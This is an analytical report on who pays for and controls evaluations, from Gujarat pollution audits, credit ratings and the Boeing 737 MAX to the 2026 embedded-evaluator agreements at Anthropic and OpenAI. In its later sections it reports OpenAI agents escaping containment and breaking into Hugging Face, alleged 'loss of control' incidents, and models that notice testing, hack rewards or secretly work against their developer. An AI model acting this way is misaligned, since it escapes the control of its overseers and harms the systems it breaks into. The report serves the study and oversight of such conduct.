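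Two papers from autumn 2026 model who audits AI systems and who pays, though neither models the official's decision. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market of six AI developers, an evaluator that publishes benchmark scores, and the customers, investors and regulator who respond to the scores. In some runs the developers, investors and regulator followed fixed rules, and in others language models made their decisions.

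In one experiment, the evaluator became a business that let developers pay to submit up to ten entries per round and have only the best score count. Paying also gave them early information about how new benchmarks would weight different skills. The experiment had a real precedent in Meta, which privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, before releasing Llama 4. Dave and colleagues cite this case and an estimate that testing 20 variants raises the expected best score by about 50 points.

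They compared the paid evaluator with the ordinary one in 30 rule-based runs but only two pairs of runs with language models. The results conflicted:

- Market concentration, on an index that runs up to 1 for a monopoly, rose by 0.041 in the rule-based runs, a difference that chance could easily explain (p of about 0.20). It fell by 0.029 in the runs with language models.
- The gap between the published scores and how well the products served customers widened in both language-model pairs, by 0.010 on average. Typical scores were around 0.7, so this is a small change.
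- The rule-based runs had suggested that customers would move toward developers that invested in safety. In the language-model runs, one developer gained about eight percentage points of market share while cutting the share of its budget that it spent on safety by about two.

Dave and colleagues attribute that developer's gain to its ability to use the extra submissions. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and two pairs of runs can't support more than that. Taking the best of several scores would be expected to widen the gap. This result is the most relevant here because the simulated evaluator never lies. The distortion comes from repeated submissions and early access, much as it comes from shopping in Skreta and Veldkamp's model. The simulation therefore can't test the suppression inequality. It also leaves out the evaluator's reputation, which both the inequality and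 the ratings model depend on.

### Deciding what the evaluator tests

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, models a company that deploys an AI system, an auditor, and an enforcement body. The company declares the mix of situations in which people will use the system, and the auditor draws its tests from that mix. A company that exaggerates the share of easy situations will pass more often without changing the product. This is a form of control over access, and it works on an auditor of perfect integrity.

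In 500 simulated cases, the auditor ran 400 tests and certified systems that it could show to fail less than 5% of the time. In the 421 cases where the true failure rate was too high, the chance of certification was 0.2% if the company honestly declared its mix of uses. If the company declared whatever mix suited it best and faced no penalty, the chance was about 46%. A large enough penalty, based on the gap between declared and actual use, reduced the chance to about 0.2%. deVadoss also shows that a finite penalty generally leaves the company some reason to shade its declaration, so the penalty limits exaggeration without ensuring complete honesty.

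The paper's other proposal affects q, the chance of exposure. The auditor would secretly pick a random sample of the system's real uses in advance and publish a sealed record of the choice, which the auditor couldn't change later. After judging how the system did on those uses, the auditor would open the record. The system could not behave better for the test because it would have no information about which uses were in the sample. The auditor could also use the sample to check the accuracy of the evaluator's original certificate, so an evaluator that had hidden frequent failures would face a much higher chance of exposure than 5%.

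The method needs real users, so an official could apply it between the stages of a release but not before the first. It is also much better at catching common failures than rare ones. If 400 sampled uses produced no failures, the official could conclude, at the paper's level of confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.9%. That limit is very little help in assessing the risk of a catastrophe that might happen once in a million uses.

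All of deVadoss's numbers come from simulations, not a real AI system. In the proposed scheme, the company pays for some audits, but deVadoss doesn't consider whether the auditor might fear losing the company's business. Whoever judges the sampled outcomes must be independent of the company, because a company that controlled the judging could corrupt the whole procedure. deVadoss calls this independence an institutional requirement that statistics can't supply.

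## Evidence on firm-paid evaluation: pollution audits, credit ratings and aircraft

Firms in other industries have long hired and paid the people who evaluate them, so researchers have been able to study how often such evaluators hide bad results. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, where engineers returned to factories and repeated the auditors' pollution measurements. In credit ratings, one agency's judgments changed when a different party began to pay it. The Boeing 737 MAX is a more extreme case, because Boeing's own employees evaluated the aircraft and approved parts of it on the government's behalf.

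### Pollution audits in Gujarat

A court set up Gujarat's audit system in 1996. Plants likely to pollute heavily need an audit every year, and each plant hires and pays its own auditor. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and to the state's Pollution Control Board. As safeguards, an audit team can take on at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm can't serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board can strike off an auditor who files false reports.

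None of this made the audits believable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit on average. Taking and analyzing the samples at a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have taken them all.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system. They included all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. For two years, 233 randomly chosen plants followed new rules while the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

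- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

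Toward the end of the second year, the engineers also re-measured pollution at some of the plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of readings for soot and dust from boilers as above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, so auditors who skipped the measurement apparently wrote down a number that would pass without attracting attention.

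Across all pollutants, auditors reported that about 85% of readings at these plants met the standard, when only about 56% did. The new rules cut these false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29 readings in every 100 to about 5. Better auditors don't explain the drop, because 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once in the second year, and auditors working under both reported more violations at the plants under the new rules.

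The plants responded by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, mostly because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of this difference, and the estimate falls to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The board rarely cut off a plant's power or threatened to close it for being slightly over the limit, but it did so more than 70% of the time when a plant exceeded the limit tenfold. Accurate audits therefore improved behavior only among the worst polluters, because the board was unlikely to act against the others.

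### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and re-measurement together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the three measures depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable and re-measurement alone would do little. If nobody re-measured the pollution, auditors could keep the higher fee, or share it with the plant, and continue to invent numbers.

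The higher fee alone probably didn't make auditors honest. Doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant, but the fee rose by only about 21,000. An honest auditor therefore earned slightly less than one who had taken the old fee and measured nothing. Rechecks changed auditors' incentives by making exposure likely. If an auditor faked ten readings and each had an independent 20% chance of being rechecked, the chance that none would be rechecked was only 11%.

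The bonus for accuracy began a year later, so its effect is easier to see. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus started. This suggests that the bonus made reports more accurate, but every auditor in the scheme became eligible at the same time, so something else in the new year could have caused the jump.

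About 30% of the plants filed no audit in a typical year, under either set of rules, and the dirtiest plants may have had the most reason not to file. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the engineers might begin to collude with auditors if the system ran longer. They tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300.

### When bond issuers began to pay

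Investors used to pay for credit ratings by subscription, but it is hard to charge for information that subscribers can copy and pass on. Companies that issue bonds also have a reason to pay, because a good rating lets them borrow more cheaply. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974.

Moody's began charging issuers four years before S&P did. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this gap to measure the effect of payment by comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A change in the economy or in regulation that affected both agencies equally can't explain this, because Moody's ratings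 would also have risen.

The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered a bond's interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a higher rating. If it had just decided that its old standards were too strict, it should have raised its other ratings too.

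The study is weaker evidence about which ratings were right, since S&P may have been too harsh when investors paid. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that raters paid by investors lean toward what those investors want, though less so when the rated company's investors are sophisticated. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop for high ratings but denies that ending the practice would be enough to make ratings accurate. The 1974 switch is good evidence that a rater shifts its ratings toward what its payer wants, but it doesn't show that a different payer would make ratings accurate.

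### Ratings of complex securities before 2008

In the years before the financial crisis, the agencies also rated large numbers of structured products. One kind, the collateralized debt obligation (CDO), pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool in layers. Investors in the top layer are paid first, so that layer can receive a high rating even when the underlying loans are risky. The arranger can rework the pool until the layers receive the ratings it wants. The arranger is also a valuable client because it may bring the agency many more deals.

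Griffin and Tang (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two teams within one credit rating agency. The team that rated new collateralized debt obligations was closer to the business side than the surveillance team that monitored them afterward. The surveillance team's judgments were more accurate, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The surveillance team may have had newer information, which would explain some of the difference. But the agency evidently had better judgment in-house than it used when it issued the ratings.

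Other studies link generous ratings to the business at stake. He, Qian and Strahan found that large issuers of mortgage-backed securities received better ratings than small ones. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business to lose. This fits Bolton and colleagues' prediction that agencies inflate ratings most for large and repeat clients.

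### How far reputation helped

Defenders of issuer payment usually argue that a rating agency depends on investors' trust and would be foolish to risk it for one fee. In 2003, Covitz and Harrison, two economists at the Federal Reserve, tested whether agencies delayed downgrades of corporate bonds to protect the issuers who paid them. They found little sign of this and concluded that concern for reputation mattered more. Even in Gujarat's corrupt audit market, there was some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more.

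*An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness of issuer paid vs investor paid ratings* notes that several later studies nevertheless found that who pays affects the average level of ratings. The two sets of results are compatible because S&P's increase after 1974 was small and selective, and an agency can avoid blatant favors while still giving good clients the benefit of the doubt. Reputation is also a better safeguard when mistakes are exposed regularly. Ordinary companies fail one at a time, and investors can compare each failure with its rating. Many mortgage securities failed together when house prices fell, after the agencies had collected years of fees.

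The first response was a 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, and the rating agencies that required issuers to pay upfront. This resembles the remedy of Bolton and colleagues, under which an issuer can't withhold the fee after seeing a bad rating. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress restricted the other services that an agency can sell to companies it rates. It also told federal regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules, which reduced the demand for favorable ratings that those rules had created.

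A Senate version of the bill would have had a board assign rating agencies to new structured products, but the final act only ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea, and issuers kept the right to choose and pay the agencies. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

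### How Boeing employees came to certify Boeing's aircraft

An aircraft manufacturer must show that a new design meets safety standards, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must find that it does. The law lets the FAA delegate much of its part to qualified people at the manufacturer. Under the current program, which dates from 2005, the manufacturer maintains a unit of employees who check designs and test results and can find, on the FAA's behalf, that they comply. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, the FAA called these employees authorized representatives. The FAA reviews their work according to the risk and then issues a type certificate, which approves the design.

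The arrangement at Boeing combined payment by the company with delegated approval, because people on its payroll made some of the findings that officials would otherwise make. When a developer hires an outside evaluator, an official who distrusts the report can still refuse approval.

Delegation gives the FAA access to expertise it would struggle to hire. The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities in other countries also do so. It intended to delegate routine, low-risk items and stay directly involved in new or safety-critical designs. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the aircraft in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it approved the design, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91.

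### The flight-control software

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them differently, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

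Boeing had a commercial reason to play down the MCAS software. Airlines would save money if pilots of older 737s could fly the new model without simulator training. According to CBS News, Boeing stood to lose up to $400 million on its contract with Southwest Airlines alone if regulators required that training. In June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to closer scrutiny in certification and more pilot training. An authorized representative agreed to the plan.

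In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speeds. Within hours the company asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' operating manual, and the agency agreed. The FAA officials who approved the request didn't learn about the redesign until after the first crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

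Some of the authorized representatives knew about the dangers:

- Four knew that in a 2012 simulator test a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds.
- In 2015 one asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS.
- In 2016 one raised concerns about faulty sensor data and about whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly.

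The committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA about the simulator test, and it concluded that the 2016 concerns never reached the agency. Boeing's representatives had raised some of these issues inside the company, so they weren't simply covering up for it, but Boeing didn't fix the problems. Some of the failures to tell the FAA broke no rule.

Boeing's own 2016 survey suggests why a representative might have kept quiet. Of the respondents, 39% said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. An authorized representative's only client was also his employer, so he had no other customers who might give him business because they trusted him to be honest.

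### Pressure inside the FAA

Moving the work back to government employees would not have removed all the pressure. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing, including on the 737 MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In a survey of the FAA's aircraft certification staff, 56% said outside influence on the agency was excessive and was affecting safety.

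The committee's staff called this regulatory capture. The repeated overruling of experts in the company's favor is the strongest evidence for that. The increase in delegation is weaker evidence, since the law permitted it and aircraft had become more complex. Democratic staff wrote the report, so readers might be cautious about its harsher language. But the staff drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records, and the two surveys came from Boeing and from an FAA contractor.

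Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations. If it had, an independent evaluator who checked only for compliance might also have passed the aircraft.

The FAA did not ground the 737 MAX after the first crash. Good Morning America reported that the FAA estimated after that crash that the aircraft could suffer more than 15 fatal accidents over about 45 years, or about one every three years, if Boeing left MCAS unchanged. The second crash came less than five months after the first. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

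### The 2020 law and the delegation in 2026

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Airliner manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information even about work it has delegated, including how systems that act without a pilot's command can fail. The FAA can't delegate findings about critical design features until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. It also approves each new member of a company's certification unit. Managers at airliner manufacturers who interfere with the unit's work can face civil penalties.

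These changes address the concealment and pressure at Boeing but don't end the delegation. The manufacturer still employs and pays the people who certify on the FAA's behalf. The duty to disclose may matter most, because Boeing's representatives had known about some of the problems for years without reporting them.

The FAA also took over a separate task from Boeing, issuing the airworthiness certificate that each finished aircraft needs before delivery. It did this for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025, Boeing and the agency began issuing the certificates in alternating weeks (FAA 2025). Earlier that month, according to American Machinist, the FAA had fined Boeing about $3.1 million for safety violations around the time a door plug failed in midair on a 737 MAX.

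On 20 July 2026 Boeing regained the authority to issue certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA and Boeing had been issuing them in alternating weeks. Much like the rotation of bank supervisors, this let the agency compare two certifiers at the same factories. The FAA (2026) based its decision on eight months of data, in which it found comparable production quality in its own weeks and Boeing's. But Boeing knew it was being evaluated, and the FAA's announcement gave no figures.

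The comparison is also of little use for understanding what went wrong with MCAS. Airways points out that the 2026 decision concerns individual aircraft, not the approval of their design. An aircraft built exactly as designed can still be dangerous if the design is flawed. Boeing also keeps its wider authority to act for the FAA, which the agency renewed for three years from June 2025.

### What the three cases have in common with frontier AI

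The cases differ in how soon anyone discovered the errors, how many clients each evaluator had, and whether anyone repeated the work.

| | Gujarat audits | Ratings before 2008 | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| When errors came to light | Within weeks, once engineers re-measured | Often after years, when borrowers defaulted | 17 months after the first commercial flight, with the first crash |
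| Clients per evaluator | Up to 15 plants per audit team each year | Many issuers, some of them large repeat clients | One, the evaluator's employer |
| Who rechecked | Almost nobody before the experiment, then independent engineers | The agency's own surveillance team | The FAA, for only part of the work |

Before the experiment, Gujarat's auditors were dishonest despite having many clients, because they had almost no risk of being caught. The same auditors became much more honest when engineers began to check their readings. Evaluators of frontier AI models have far fewer possible clients, so their honesty depends even more on such checks.

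Rechecking a model can be easier than rechecking a factory, because a factory's emissions may change in the ten days between two visits, while a developer can keep an exact copy of the tested model and give a second team the same access. However, the auditors and engineers in Gujarat used the same standard methods and legal limits. Evaluators of AI models often have neither, so two honest teams may disagree, and a gap between their results would be weaker evidence of dishonesty. Rechecks would work best for tests with fixed questions and agreed scoring.

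AI models are complex, so evaluating them is more like rating CDOs than rating ordinary bonds. Reputation may restrain AI evaluators even less than it restrained the rating agencies. Investors can judge an agency by thousands of rated bonds that have defaulted or been repaid, but developers release far fewer frontier models by which to judge an evaluator.

Of the three cases, Boeing's most resembles AI in the gap between what the company knew and what the regulator knew. An AI developer's staff run most of the tests, and they may discover a danger that no outside evaluator thought to look for. Developers also change models and safeguards after outsiders have tested them, as Boeing changed MCAS. If a developer can decide for itself that an update is too minor to report, it can avoid a second review, as Boeing hoped to avoid closer scrutiny by calling MCAS an addition to an old system. Even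 an evaluator independent of the developer would miss the change unless someone was required to report it.

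## Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An evaluator who works inside a developer's offices is more likely to notice a late change than one who tests a copy of the model. Until autumn 2026 most evaluators tested copies. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company had since GPT-4 let other organizations test early versions of its models before release, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of hacking, deception and several other dangers. The testers could see how a model behaved but generally not the company's internal records.

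### The September pledges and the White House Accord

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. Sam Altman promised embedded evaluators at OpenAI the same day, including "employee-like access" to internal systems.

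The phrase is vague, since an accountant and a safety researcher are both employees but see very different things. In October, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, suggested a clearer standard. Mother Jones reports that METR wanted evaluators to have, ideally, the same access as an employee studying similar questions, including access to training code.

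On 29 September President Trump and executives of six AI companies unveiled the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). At a meeting on 3 December, CNA reported, the White House and the companies set dates:

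- By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire its external auditor, form an internal team and announce a process for internal controls, including controls that keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review whether it has complied.

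So a company may hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards for the controls. The company also writes those standards itself and can make them easy to meet. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has said its new agreements with evaluators support its commitments under the Accord. Because the Accord is voluntary, OpenAI largely decides for itself whether the agreements are enough.

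### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

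Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks of its architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it, after an internal check. It encourages its staff to talk to the evaluators as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the evaluators' work.

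Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Anthropic's public pledge probably helped METR, because a refusal from such a prominent evaluator would have embarrassed the company.

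Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

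In September, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is to run evaluations and adversarial tests. NPR reported at the end of that month that Accenture's evaluators would have employee-like access, but in October Anthropic said that every partnership except METR's was at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to other companies. Neither company mentioned the possible conflict of interest in its press release, according to NPR. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may be too large to depend on Anthropic, but it still has a commercial reason to avoid a report that frightens Anthropic's customers.

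In the tables below, "not reported" means that news coverage leaves a term out, although the contract may well include it.

| Anthropic's evaluators | METR | SecureBio | Accenture (Faculty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays, and how | Donors; METR takes no fee, but AI companies supply free access and computing | Not reported | Not reported |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams, with three exclusions | Narrow; one chapter of a risk report | More limited than METR's |
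| Who chooses the staff interviewed | Not reported; Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Not reported | Not reported |
| Who may redact | Anthropic, in fixed categories | Anthropic, by withholding approval | Not reported |
| What the evaluator may publish | Findings on risks, incidents and practices | Only what Anthropic approves | Less than METR |
| Who can end the arrangement | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

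### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). The first assessments focus on models during training and internal use.

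Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. They will check four claims: that training didn't reward such behavior, that tough tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable.

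Apollo has accepted a tighter rule on information from OpenAI employees. It can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a safety monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo could check the logs. If OpenAI won't confirm a claim, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule keeps gossip out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI hold back an accurate account that Apollo can't verify another way.

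Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the terms of its pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff have six weeks from early December to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting credit for a task without doing what the developer wanted). They can read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which models reason before answering, which may help them tell whether a model has recognized that it is being tested. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to see how the models act when they believe nobody is watching.

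Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run and has preliminarily agreed to a separate test of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR proposed.

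Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. Its researchers will monitor and debug training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

| OpenAI's evaluators | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays, and how | Fee not reported; OpenAI supplies tools and computing | Not reported | Donors; METR takes no fee | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
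| Access | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Model internals and training runs | Records and checkpoints from one training run | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Who chooses the staff interviewed | OpenAI | Not reported | Not reported | OpenAI |
| Who may redact | OpenAI, for confidentiality | OpenAI, for confidentiality | OpenAI, for confidentiality | OpenAI, for confidentiality |
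| What the evaluator may publish | Two reports, with limits on what staff said | Lessons from the work | Its findings | Results on released models only |
| Who can end the arrangement | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Transluce's announcement doesn't say |

At least one model that Transluce can examine is for internal use only, and Transluce can't publish any results about it. The board committee will receive the full results. The people who could most use them to argue against a release won't have them until OpenAI releases the model.

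### Is this what Altman promised?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Other criticism is mostly about contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Her comments appear in an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

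Employees often know which tests a company skipped or which result worried people, so this restriction hinders an evaluator more than losing a few documents would. It hinders the evaluator most when an employee wants to report a problem without the company finding out.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as "deep" and aimed at the most important safety claims.

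The lack of standards explains why the agreements vary, but not why they fall short of the promise. Anthropic had no standard to follow either when it gave METR wider access a month earlier. But Anthropic has reported such access for only one evaluator, and SecureBio needs approval before publishing, a stricter condition than any Apollo or Transluce has described at OpenAI.

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots as useful, voluntary work by OpenAI but thinks they don't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge, which Mowshowitz takes as a sign that the company may be backing away from it.

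Both companies have further reasons to care about what evaluators publish. According to ITPro, California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and an evaluator's findings could become evidence. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

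The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes the researchers' account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed he was really fired for warning for months that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned that employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next.

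OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, according to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. On 9 October its research leaders added that an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in an open letter. They said that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and remained committed to embedded evaluators. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces their note, which also says that OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

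Both accounts give the handling of information as the stated reason, but they differ on whether it was the true one. The details that would settle this are in an investigation OpenAI has chosen not to discuss. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR five weeks later, so his fear came true at most partly, through the narrower scope.

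Even if OpenAI's account is right, the dismissals probably made its evaluators' work harder. An employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't tell which conversations with METR are safe, so a cautious one will say less. OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty by publishing rules on what staff may tell evaluators, without discussing the three researchers.

### Whether METR can check Anthropic

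METR has the widest access of any of these evaluators, but it may still be unable to check Anthropic because its team is small, Anthropic can stop cooperating, and the two organizations' staff may be too close.

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, one of several commentators in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. In 2014, the Federal Reserve's teams at the largest American banks were about three times the size of the evaluator team at Anthropic.

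Krell's objection applies mostly to a general assurance that nothing is wrong, since small teams can answer narrow questions. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated the Hugging Face break-in with only six days in OpenAI's offices, or at most 18 person-days of work there. According to Korbak, they revealed the scale of the incident. But they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as much less reliable than a person's. With six people, METR can probably investigate a few suspicions well, but it will have to leave others uninvestigated.

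A larger team also makes it harder to keep a finding quiet. Suppose, for illustration, that each member has an independent 5% chance of eventually revealing a suppressed finding. The chance that at least one member reveals it is then about 26% for a team of six and about 10% for a team of two. METR's binding agreements with Anthropic would make unauthorized disclosure less likely.

The bank comparison is weakest on access, because a bank must admit its examiners, while no law requires Anthropic to admit METR. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR wrote that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But the companies supply access and tokens (the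 units in which they charge for using a model), which METR also uses for its own research and engineering. If Anthropic withdrew them, METR would lose support for that work as well as the evaluation assignment.

Ending the arrangement would hurt Anthropic too, because it made its promise in public and METR could say why it had left. That protects METR against being openly expelled, but much less against small delays or a narrower scope next year.

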